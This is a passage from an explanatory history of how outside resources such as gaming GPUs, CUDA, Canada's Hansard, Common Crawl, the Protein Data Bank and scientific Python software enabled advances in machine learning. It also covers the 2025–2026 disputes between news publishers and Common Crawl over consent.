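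The group then wrote GPU code for convolutional networks, which ran 10 to 60 times as fast as its CPU version, depending on the network. In 2011 its networks won contests in recognising traffic signs and handwritten Chinese characters. They correctly identified 99.46% of the traffic signs, compared with 98.84% for people. The group won these contests a year before AlexNet's victory, using the same kind of hardware, but attracted less attention. Recognising digits or traffic signs is a narrow task, and computer vision researchers could reasonably doubt that the method would work on photographs of a thousand kinds of object until AlexNet's results on ImageNet showed that it did.

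In 2012 Google trained a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The network learned to detect cats without labels. In 2013 Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford, working with an Nvidia researcher, trained a network of the same size, with a billion parameters, in a couple of days on three servers full of GPUs. With 16 servers they could train one with 11 billion parameters. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a smaller count of two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the abstract of the 2013 paper specifies three machines. Fast connections between the servers also contributed to the improvement.

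The gains in these tests vary from about fourfold to 70-fold because the researchers used different chips, networks and CPU programs, and a slow CPU program increases the measured gain for any GPU. But the GPU's advantage generally grew with the size of the network and was largest for the kind of network that researchers most wanted to try.

### AlexNet's code

The AlexNet team consisted of three machine learning insiders: Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who were students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. The original program contains about 6,000 lines of CUDA code. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost $500 each at launch.

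Much of the design follows from the limits of those cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network they wanted. They put half of the neurons on each card and limited communication time by letting the cards exchange results only at certain layers. For example, neurons in the third layer could take input from both cards, while those in the fourth could take input only from their own. The network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a single-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

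To stop the network from memorising its training pictures, they trained it on cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions. The CPU prepared each batch of these while the GPUs were training on the previous one, so the extra pictures added no time.

Some of AlexNet's training speed came from an idea within machine learning. Neurons in earlier networks usually passed their totals through a smooth curve that flattened out at both ends, which made learning slow. AlexNet replaced negative totals with zero instead, which made training several times faster. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron. The gain was similar in size to some of the gains from hardware.

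Hardware was still the main limit, according to the paper. The team could have used a bigger network with more memory on the cards or more willingness to wait. The team expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve its results. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

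### The hardware lottery

If networks with many layers needed suitable chips to succeed, a lack of suitable hardware may have held back other good ideas too. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the time, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her earliest example is Charles Babbage, who in 1837 designed a machine that could in theory be programmed to do any calculation. He never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main principles about a century later, when they could use vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar.

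Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had versions of backpropagation by the 1960s and 1970s, and had combined it with image filters by 1989, but most of the field took no interest until the 2010s. Hooker blames this largely on CPUs, which pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel and so handle large matrix multiplications poorly. The main languages of AI research, LISP and Prolog, also favoured a rival approach by making it easy to write logical rules, and from the 1960s to the mid-1980s most researchers worked on systems built from such rules.

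A few groups did build special machines. The Connection Machine of 1985 ran many processors at once, but Hooker writes that most such computers were designed for logic programs and were poorly suited to neural networks. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after DARPA's funding ended. In the 1990s other groups made chips for neural networks, but each new version cost too much and there were no consumers to share the cost.

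Machine translation is a similar case. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och presented a translation system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. The system relied on counts of short word sequences, which ordinary processors can store and look up easily. Each doubling of the data improved translation by a similar amount, and the method dominated for about a decade. Neural networks then abruptly overtook it, a change Saphra and colleagues attribute to methods that took advantage of new hardware.

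Capsule networks are a more recent example. Their designers wanted to fix the trouble image networks have with rotated objects and with how parts fit together. The calculations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because those are built for matrix multiplication. Capsule networks may be a worse idea, but if every large test takes far more computing time than a test of a standard network, researchers will find it hard to tell.

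One objection is that researchers also shape hardware, so the most useful ideas eventually get the hardware they need. Since its Volta generation in 2017, Nvidia has given its GPUs tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add up the results. It has also added lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster and still accurate enough for training. Google designed its own chips for neural networks.

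This objection is much stronger for the present than for the years before AlexNet. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it makes commercial sense only if its use will last more than three years. Companies therefore build for methods that have already succeeded. Hooker also argues that chips tailored to today's networks make it harder for a different idea to succeed. Before AlexNet, neural network researchers had argued since the early 1980s that they needed machines with many processors working at once, but for most of the next three decades nobody sold them one at a price they could afford. They were lucky that gamers wanted something similar.

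Hooker's account of the lost decades is less well supported. Researchers in 1990 also lacked ImageNet and some of the tricks that make deep networks train well, so a GPU alone might have achieved little. Software can also make up for a lack of hardware. In 2013 an academic group with modest computers won a major contest for translation into English because it had a more efficient program for storing word counts. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

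The argument complicates the distinction between resources and ideas, because GPUs make some learning methods much easier to try than others. Game buyers therefore had some unintended influence over which methods succeeded.

### AlexNet without gaming chips

The IDSIA group's tests allow a rough estimate of AlexNet's training time on CPUs. If GPUs were 10 to 60 times as fast, a training run of five and a half days would have taken about two to eleven months on the same number of CPUs. One such run would have been feasible, but researchers need many runs to find a design that works, and the Toronto students could hardly have managed that.

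Researchers could have waited for faster CPUs. If computing speed doubles every two years, a k-fold gain takes 2 × log₂(k) years. A tenfold gain would therefore take about seven years and a 60-fold gain about twelve, which would have delayed AlexNet until between 2019 and 2024. The wait might have been longer because CPU progress was slowing.

A rich company could train large neural networks without gaming chips. Google's network of 2012 had far more parameters than AlexNet and ran entirely on CPUs. After further training with labels, it classified pictures into about 20,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, which was 70% better than the previous best. AlexNet won on a different test and had a different design. Even so, Google had the machines, the dataset and researchers who believed in neural networks, so it could probably have produced something as convincing as AlexNet within a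 few years. Without gaming chips, the first success might therefore have come only slightly later. But few universities could afford a thousand machines, so other groups would have found the result much harder to copy, and it would have spread through the field much more slowly.

Custom chips were unlikely to come first, because companies had little reason to pay for one before neural networks had proved useful, and the attempts of the 1990s had failed for lack of buyers. Once neural networks had proved useful, funding followed quickly. Peddie counted 138 companies in 18 countries making or designing AI processors in 2025. If Google had shown the value of neural networks on CPUs, it would have had good reason to design a neural network chip, and could have had it ready two or three years later.

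Nvidia was easier to replace than gaming chips in general. Oh and Jung had used an ATI card, and ATI brought out its own way of programming its chips directly at about the time of CUDA, but it did not last. AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, lost more than $3 billion in each of the next two years, while Nvidia kept paying for CUDA. A healthier AMD might well have supplied the chips for AlexNet. If there had been no convenient way to program a GPU, researchers would have had to keep expressing their calculations as drawing operations. The Microsoft group had shown that this could work, but fewer people would have tried it.

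Gaming GPUs therefore have a stronger claim to being a decisive contribution than WordNet, which a list of common nouns might have replaced. Insiders had to write the programs, but they could not have made the chips, and only very large companies could use the main alternative. Whether CUDA was decisive depends more on how long a rival would have taken to offer something as good.

### Gaming and AI in 2026

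Nvidia no longer counts as an outsider, since most of its business is now selling computers for AI. In the year to January 2026, its gaming sales rose 41% to a record $16.0 billion, but this was only 7% of its total sales of $215.9 billion. Data centres, where most AI systems run, brought in $193.7 billion.

In May 2026 Nvidia stopped reporting gaming sales separately. It now groups PCs and game consoles with workstations, robots and cars in a category called Edge Computing. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had sales of $115.8 billion, of which data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) gives the data centre share as about 93%, which leaves $8.2 billion for everything else. At that quarter's rate, data centres bring in as much in two weeks as gaming did in its record year.

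Sales in Edge Computing, the rest of the business, were 42% higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The category is too broad for this to show that gaming grew. When its sales rose 29% in the quarter to April, Nvidia attributed the increase to workstations. The company also said that high prices for memory and whole computers had slowed demand for consumer PCs, according to the hardware news site Wccftech.

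AI is one cause of those prices. Data-centre GPUs use stacks of DRAM, the memory that PCs and phones also need, so AI companies and makers of consumer devices compete for the output of the same factories. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, which cover more than memory, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October.

Machine learning has benefited gamers in turn. Nvidia's gaming cards now include tensor cores, which run neural networks that fill in missing pixels and generate extra frames, making games look sharper and run more smoothly than they otherwise would on the same card.

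## Web text and other records made for other purposes

Faster chips let researchers train larger networks, which need more examples to learn from. For language, the examples are text, almost all of it written by people for human readers. In an early case, researchers at IBM used the record of the Canadian parliament to build a translation system in the late 1980s.

### The Canadian parliamentary record

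IBM's speech recognition group wanted a statistical model of English that could estimate how likely any sequence of words was. Building one required computer-readable text, which was scarce in the 1970s. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes the sources the group found over the years, which included patents on lasers, a physicist's letters, news agency stories, and 60 million words from a publisher of Braille books. The largest of these English collections held about 100 million words of legal depositions, which IBM had paid hundreds of typists to enter while it fought a government antitrust suit. An oil company was nervous about handing over whole documents, so it let IBM take only a sorted list of 11-word snippets. The group then got permission to compress the list however it liked, and did so by rejoining the snippets into the original documents.

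Translation required the same text in two languages, which was harder to find. Sometime in the 1980s the IBM computer scientist John Cocke learned from a stranger on a plane that Canada kept its parliament's proceedings, known as Hansard, in computer-readable English and French. Canadian law requires both versions, and government translators work through the night to produce them. Our Languages' *Behind the scenes at Parliamentary Debates* (2020), a Canadian government page, puts the present team at about 40 people.

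IBM obtained about 100 million words of English text and the corresponding French. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) says the text came from the Canadian government. But Christine Mitchell reports in the Canadian magazine The Walrus that nobody knows who sent IBM the tape or whether they had permission.

To translate a French sentence F, the IBM program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

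Pr(E) × Pr(F | E)

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence E, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn E into the French sentence F. The group estimated both from Hansard. It first matched about three million pairs of sentences by comparing their lengths, and about 99% of the pairs were translations. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then repeatedly raised the probability of word pairs that kept appearing in matched sentences.

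The program learned parliamentary customs as well as the two languages. It gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the French translation of "hear", because members show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" in English and "Bravo!" in French.

In a small test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program produced reasonable translations of 35 of 73 sentences, or 48%. Correcting all of its output took 776 keystrokes, while typing the translations from scratch took 1,916.

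The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, long before the data was available. Brown and colleagues blame the delay on weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. Canada's experience suggests that data alone was not enough. As Mitchell recounts, the Canadian government paid for research on automatic translation from 1965 to 1981, with Hansard as a main target. A group in Saskatchewan worked from the frequency and order of words, much as IBM later did, but the government cut its funding. The government instead backed a group in Montreal that wrote grammars and dictionaries by hand and succeeded only with weather bulletins.

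IBM needed a large bilingual record, though not necessarily Canada's Hansard. Researchers later used the proceedings of the European Parliament and the United Nations in the same way. Without Hansard, statistical translation would probably have started some years later, when other records became available in electronic form. A 1995 release, which combined copies from IBM and the telephone research company Bellcore, made Hansard available to other researchers too (Linguistic Data Consortium's *Hansard French/English* (1995)).

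### Common Crawl before language models

The web contains far more text than any parliament's records, but in the early 2000s only search engine companies had large copies of it. In 2003 Google bought an advertising software company that Gil Elbaz had co-founded, and he then worked at Google for four years. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), he left because he worried that Google's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". In 2007 he founded Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages roughly as a search engine does and gives them away.

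Elbaz paid for nearly all of Common Crawl. His foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and Microsoft gave $155,000. Around 2020, Common Crawl had one employee.

Common Crawl's program, CCBot, follows links and saves the pages it finds. In 2023, when Baack did his interviews, it saved about three billion pages in a typical month. It cannot visit everything, so since 2017 it has favoured sites with a high harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum of 1/d over all other sites that lead to it through links, where d is the smallest number of links needed to reach it. For example, if three sites link to a blog directly and four more are two links away, the blog scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Sites with higher scores are more likely to be in the crawl and have more of their pages in it.

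Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive holds a "very, very small" part of the web, although people often call it a copy of the internet. It contains text and page code but few images or PDFs. It has only a sample of pages from each site, so some Wikipedia articles are missing. Facebook has long blocked the crawler. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and many multilingual sites send it their English version. Small communities that few other sites link to are also less likely to appear.

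Common Crawl tries to keep out spam but otherwise removes very little. Its director gave the example of hate speech, which a researcher might want to measure but couldn't if Common Crawl had already deleted it.

For most of the archive's history, researchers from various fields were its main users. In 2013 Jason Smith and colleagues searched it for pages that existed in two languages, many of them from hotel booking sites, and used them for machine translation. Companies also built products on it, including the image search service TinEye. The director said it was "a sleepy project" for its first 15 years, though more than 8,000 research papers had cited it by 2023.

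### What GPT-3 read

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The first version of ChatGPT descended from it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, lists five sources of text. Two are collections of books from the internet. WebText2 is a set of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. OpenAI did not sample the sources in proportion to their size, so the model read some of them several times and others only in part. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in total, and the number of times it read a source is therefore

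300 billion × share of the sample ÷ tokens available

For Common Crawl this is 300 × 0.60 ÷ 410 = 0.44, so the model read less than half of the filtered text.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of tokens available | Share of the sample | Times read (calculated) | Times read (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
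| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The shares of the sample add up to 101% because OpenAI rounded them. Rounding can also explain most of the differences between the last two columns, but not the one for WebText2. The calculated figure there would be at least 3.3 even with the most favourable rounding, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

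Common Crawl made up 82% of the text available for training GPT-3 but only 60% of the text used in training. OpenAI considered WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia to be of higher quality, so it used them more and accepted a little memorisation as a result. A typical passage from Wikipedia appeared in training about seven times as often as one from Common Crawl.

People often confuse Common Crawl's share of the tokens available for training GPT-3 with its share of the tokens used. Baack writes that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, and Common Crawl says the same on its website, but that is the share available. The New York Times gave the correct figure, 60%, when it sued OpenAI in 2023 (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

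Baack also argues that GPT-3 would have been impossible without Common Crawl, though there is some room for doubt. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its other four sources contained 89 billion in total. Repeating those sources 3.4 times on average would have supplied enough tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia about that many times anyway. But the text would have been much less varied, and a larger model would have needed more of it.

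OpenAI could also have crawled the web itself. It had already collected WebText2 that way, and it later ran its own general crawler, as Google, Microsoft and Meta did. Common Crawl operated for 15 years on about $4 million, so a large company could easily have paid for something similar.

Universities and small companies had fewer alternatives to Common Crawl. Baack's survey of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64% used filtered versions of it. The makers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, included some of it because leaving it out would have made their model hard to compare with earlier ones. Like gaming chips, Common Crawl probably affected how many groups could build language models more than whether anyone would.

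### How insiders filtered the text

Raw web pages include menus, error messages, advertisements and many copies of the same text. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's monthly archives for 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes, or a little over 1%.

Nobody could read and judge that much text, so the team used Reddit votes as an automatic sign of quality. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that OpenAI included a page in WebText2 if somebody had linked to it on Reddit and received at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This produced 20.3 million documents.

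OpenAI then trained a simple classifier to tell the original WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from raw Common Crawl pages. It gave each page in Common Crawl a score s between 0 and 1, and the filtering program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. With the distribution OpenAI chose, the probability of keeping a page was

(2 − s)⁻⁹

The program kept every page that scored 1, 42% of those that scored 0.9, under 3% of those that scored 0.5, and one in 512 of those that scored 0. The team let a few low-scoring pages through on purpose, so the training data would also include writing unlike the examples. The team found that this filtering improved the model's predictions on several other kinds of text. Another program removed near-duplicates, which reduced the datasets by about 10% on average.

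Reddit votes determined which pages entered WebText2 and supplied many of the examples of good writing used to filter Common Crawl. Together, WebText2 and the filtered Common Crawl made up about four-fifths of the text used to train GPT-3.

Reddit's users had voted only to show that they liked a post, perhaps because it was funny or because they agreed with it. Insiders at OpenAI adapted these votes into a measure of writing quality. Baack objects that Reddit's users are too similar to one another to judge for everyone, and that some belong to abusive communities whose favourite links may also have passed the test. A strict classifier can also favour pages that merely look like its training examples.

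Google made C4, another widely used dataset, from a single Common Crawl archive in 2019. Google deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms, which removed harmless pages by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Such filtering choices can affect the values a model expresses as well as its fluency.

The first GPT model was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of more than 11,000 books. GPT-3 used two book collections that OpenAI has never released, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), so outsiders cannot check which books they contain. *The Pile* (2021), by contrast, states that the books in its open dataset came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The dataset includes books because long texts help a model learn to keep a story coherent.

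### Writers, archivists and voters

The GPT-3 paper thanks the "millions of people who created content" used to train the model, and those who indexed that content or voted for it. Nearly all of these people were outsiders, and machine learning depended on some kinds of their work more than others.

The people who wrote GPT-3's training text would have been the hardest contributors to replace. Its five sources contained about 499 billion tokens, or roughly 370 billion words. One person writing 1,000 words a day would need about a million years to produce that much. No company could have paid people to write it all, but GPT-3 would have been much the same without any one of the original writers.

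Common Crawl's staff saved other groups a good deal of work, but a rich company could have done that work itself. Reddit's voters were even easier to replace. When Meta built its LLaMA model in 2023, it selected web pages without Reddit by training a filter to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia articles cite.

Most of the writers did not choose to help, and many would have refused. A contribution usually means something a person gives, so it is odd to say that a journalist contributed an article that OpenAI took without asking. Choice matters for credit and payment, but language models depended on the text regardless. The people who bought graphics cards to play games did not choose to help neural networks either. For counting purposes, the text is best treated as one resource with many writers, and the archive as a separate resource that others could have replaced.

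Elbaz did choose to help, in that he wanted people to use the archive for things he had not thought of. Wikipedia's editors made a similar choice by publishing under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work, even commercially, provided they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Language models' output rarely includes credit, so some editors may feel that AI companies have used their work without fully meeting the licence's conditions.

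### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

Biologists built and deliberately shared the data behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. In 1971 researchers set up the Protein Data Bank to share the results, starting with seven structures. Scientific journals later required authors to deposit their structures, and by 2020 the archive had about 170,000.

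Biologists also built the test for predictions of protein shape, a contest called CASP. John Moult and colleagues started it in 1994 because researchers kept announcing prediction methods that worked well on proteins whose shapes they already knew. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just found, or soon will, but have not published. Contestants receive only the sequence of amino acids and must submit a predicted shape before the real one is published. Independent assessors then compare the two. The main score, out of 100, is the average of four percentages, which are the proportions of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions when the two shapes are lined up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom.

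The timing of CASP makes it very hard for a program to have seen the answers in training, but tests of language models are much less secure. OpenAI tried to remove the text of its benchmarks from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team found that several benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data and had to omit those results from the paper.

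DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered the second version of AlphaFold in CASP in 2020. Its median score was 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The Protein Data Bank is more likely than Common Crawl to have been decisive. Its managers estimate that finding one structure costs roughly $100,000, so replacing 170,000 of them would have cost about $17 billion, and no AI laboratory would have spent that on an unproven method. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, would have been much cheaper to replace, but it gave biologists a reason to believe the result.

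Insiders still contributed a great deal. The first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 with a median score of a little under 60 on the hardest proteins, and the second scored 87 on them in 2020. The Protein Data Bank grew by less than a fifth between the two contests, so most of the improvement must have come from DeepMind's new design.

Biologists contributed an idea to AlphaFold as well as resources. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species gives clues about which parts of the chain are close together. Researchers had been making such comparisons since the 1990s, and AlphaFold relies on them too.

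### Disputes over consent in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the biologists, who had agreed to share their structures, news publishers had not agreed to share their articles. On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation of Common Crawl by the journalist Alex Reisner. According to the trade news site PPC Land, he found that the archive held millions of paywalled articles and that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had used it to train their models. Reisner also found articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them, and he accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers.

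Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied the accusation the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He says that CCBot does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls, and that it obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner does not want crawled. He also says that nobody can edit the archive's files without damaging them, so when asked to remove pages, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools.

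The two accounts of paywalls are largely compatible. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. CCBot saves the page without running the script, so it gets the full text without breaking into anything. Publishers could avoid this by sending the text only to subscribers, but CCBot does collect articles they meant to sell.

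Skrenta's position on removal is weaker, because his explanation implies that the old text is still there. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance that about half of its members' content "has been removed". That claim is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit, unless the lawyer meant only that the search tools no longer showed the content.

The two sides also disagree about how much of Common Crawl's funding comes from AI companies. Skrenta describes their donations as a small fraction of what Common Crawl needs. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American publishers, calculated from the tax filings for 2024 that over 60% of donated funds came from donors close to AI companies or data brokers. PPC Land (2026) reports that more than half of that money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. Skrenta and the association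 could both be right if the association's total leaves out Elbaz's support, or if Common Crawl was spending savings.

Common Crawl was clearly outside the field of machine learning when OpenAI used its archive for GPT-3. Its position is less clear now that AI companies help fund it and it advertises its role in training their models. It had about 18 staff by 2026.

The association sent its figures to Common Crawl in April 2026 with a list of demands. The main ones, listed in News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, are to delete articles when a publisher asks and to forbid the use of the archive for AI. CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that opted out through the letter, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The association also notes in the letter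 that under Common Crawl's terms, users must cover its costs if their AI work leads to a copyright claim. The association sees this as a tacit admission that such work is illegal, but it may only be a sensible precaution while the law is unsettled.

In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, told Common Crawl to stop copying its members' protected work. By then the News/Media Alliance's entry alone accounted for more than 900 news sites on the opt-out list. Tobitt quotes the group's lawyer as saying that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should have asked permission first.

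Defenders of crawling worry that such restrictions would also stop other uses of it. Tori Noble, in a June 2026 article on the technology blog Techdirt, points out that journalists use automated access to investigate discrimination and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old pages. She accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and that publishers have reason to fear for their income. Common Crawl could not have existed on its budget if it had needed permission from every site, and the researchers who used it before 2020 would have had nothing comparable.

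Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, report that less information is now openly available and that the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear. They blame both AI companies and publishers. Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers, but AI companies send far fewer. PPC Land reports that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for each visitor the company sent back, and OpenAI's fetched 1,091. Some AI companies have also ignored websites' instructions or signed exclusive deals for data. Publishers have responded with blocks and lawsuits.

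The courts have not settled the matter. In November 2024 a judge dismissed the news site Raw Story's case against OpenAI because the site had not shown that it suffered any specific harm. The New York Times's case was still going in July 2026, when the newspaper and 16 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

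Some owners of text now charge for its use. Reddit signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, though the payments go to the company, not to the users who wrote and voted on the posts. Since July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has offered websites a way to charge crawlers for each page.

How much publishers can charge depends partly on how well AI developers can manage without their text. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study which found that models trained only on pages whose owners had not opted out learned general knowledge almost as well as models trained on the opted-out pages too. Common Crawl has an interest in that result, but the result is plausible because many websites repeat the same basic facts. Publishers are in a stronger position with recent news and specialist reporting, which AI companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

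## Scientific software and preprint servers built outside machine learning

A researcher who trains a neural network may write only a few hundred lines of code, but that code relies on a great deal of software written by others. Scientists working on space missions, ultrasound scans and brain recordings wrote some of it. A physicist started arXiv, the website where machine learning researchers now post most of their papers before publication.

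### BLAS

In the early 1970s, programs for solving equations spent much of their time in a few short loops. One computed the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers in pairs and adds up the results. Programmers at each laboratory wrote their own versions, and a loop that was fast on one make of computer could be slow on another. Charles Lawson and Fred Krogh of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Richard Hanson of Sandia Laboratories and David Kincaid of the University of Texas proposed standard names for the loops. A programmer could call SDOT, the single-precision dot product, on any machine, and an expert on that machine could write a fast version. The four developed these Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, or BLAS, as volunteers between 1973 and 1977 and published them in a journal in 1979.

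Lawson trained as an optometrist before turning to mathematics. In *An interview with Charles L. Lawson* (Haigh, 2004), he describes helping the laboratory's engineers and scientists with their calculations, including the tables of planetary positions that spacecraft missions need.

The gain in speed depended on the machine. In *Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms for Fortran Usage*, Lawson, Hanson and colleagues report that on a CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the period, their dot product routine was up to 3.1 times as fast as the same loop in ordinary Fortran. With lists of ten numbers it was slower, because calling a separate routine takes time. On an IBM 360/67 the routine was never faster, because IBM's compiler already turned the loop into nearly perfect machine code.

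None of the 38 original routines multiplied two matrices, because the group accepted only operations with a single loop. A programmer had to call SDOT once for every number in the answer. *A set of level 3 basic linear algebra subprograms* (Dongarra, Du Croz and colleagues, 1990) added matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks use most. A dot product of two lists of n numbers takes about 2n arithmetic steps and reads 2n numbers, or about one step per number. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps but involves only 3n² numbers, including the answer. When n is 1,000, this is about 667 steps per number. Fetching numbers from memory is slow, so a good matrix routine fetches each one only a few times and uses it hundreds of times.

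BLAS sped up neural networks before GPUs did. In 2006, a Microsoft group used an optimised version of BLAS to run its character-reading networks faster on a CPU.

### NumPy, IPython and Matplotlib

Guido van Rossum designed Python in the late 1980s as a general-purpose language, with no special support for tables of numbers. Scientists added that support, and according to *SciPy 1.0* (Virtanen, Gommers and colleagues, 2019), many of them were graduate students without a computer science education who often worked without their advisers' blessing.

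In 1995 Jim Hugunin, a graduate student at MIT, started the discussion that led to Numeric, an early package for arrays (tables with any number of dimensions). One of its first uses was to control simulations of nuclear fusion. The institute that ran the Hubble Space Telescope's science operations found Numeric unsuitable for large images and wrote a second package, which was slow with small arrays. Travis Oliphant, who had written scientific routines in Python as a doctoral student in medical imaging at the Mayo Clinic, combined the two packages as NumPy in 2005.

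Fernando Pérez was a physics student at the University of Colorado in 2001 when he wrote IPython, which lets a user run one command at a time and see the result. John Hunter, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, liked the plotting functions in MATLAB, a commercial language for numerical work. But his laboratory's licence depended on a dongle, a small device that unlocks the software, and he had trouble getting access to it. He wrote his own plotting library, Matplotlib, and released it in 2003.

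Machine learning researchers adopted these tools, though none was made for their field. By 2019 almost half of the machine learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used SciPy, a library of scientific routines built on NumPy.

A NumPy array is a block of memory with a description of how to read it. *Array Programming with NumPy* (Harris, Millman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a table with four rows and three columns, where each number takes up 8 bytes. The description records that the next column is 8 bytes away and the next row is 24 bytes away. Swapping these two distances turns rows into columns without moving any data. NumPy runs only on CPUs, so machine learning researchers had to write their own array libraries for GPUs. They often copied NumPy's commands, which made the new libraries easier to learn.

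### One line of PyTorch

PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks, made mostly by insiders at Facebook and other technology companies. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, show how to write a simple layer of a network. Its main line multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights:

```
t = torch.mm(activations, self.w)
```

When a program reaches this line, four things happen:

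1. Python reads the line and passes the two tables to PyTorch.
2. PyTorch's core, written in the faster language C++, records the operation so that it can calculate derivatives later by reverse-mode differentiation, the general method behind backpropagation. It also checks whether the tables are in the memory of a CPU or a GPU.
3. On a CPU, PyTorch calls the BLAS routine for matrix multiplication, usually in a version by Intel or in the free version OpenBLAS. On an Nvidia GPU, it normally calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's own version of BLAS.
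4. The processor does the arithmetic. On a GPU, this means running a program that Nvidia's engineers wrote for CUDA.

| Layer | Who made it | Outsiders or insiders at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Van Rossum and other programmers | Outsiders |
| Commands for whole arrays | Makers of earlier languages and of NumPy | Outsiders |
| PyTorch's own code | Machine learning researchers and engineers | Insiders |
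| BLAS standard | Specialists in numerical computing | Outsiders |
| CPU versions of BLAS | Chip makers and numerical programmers | Mostly outsiders |
| CUDA, cuBLAS and the GPU | Nvidia | Outsiders at first, insiders now |

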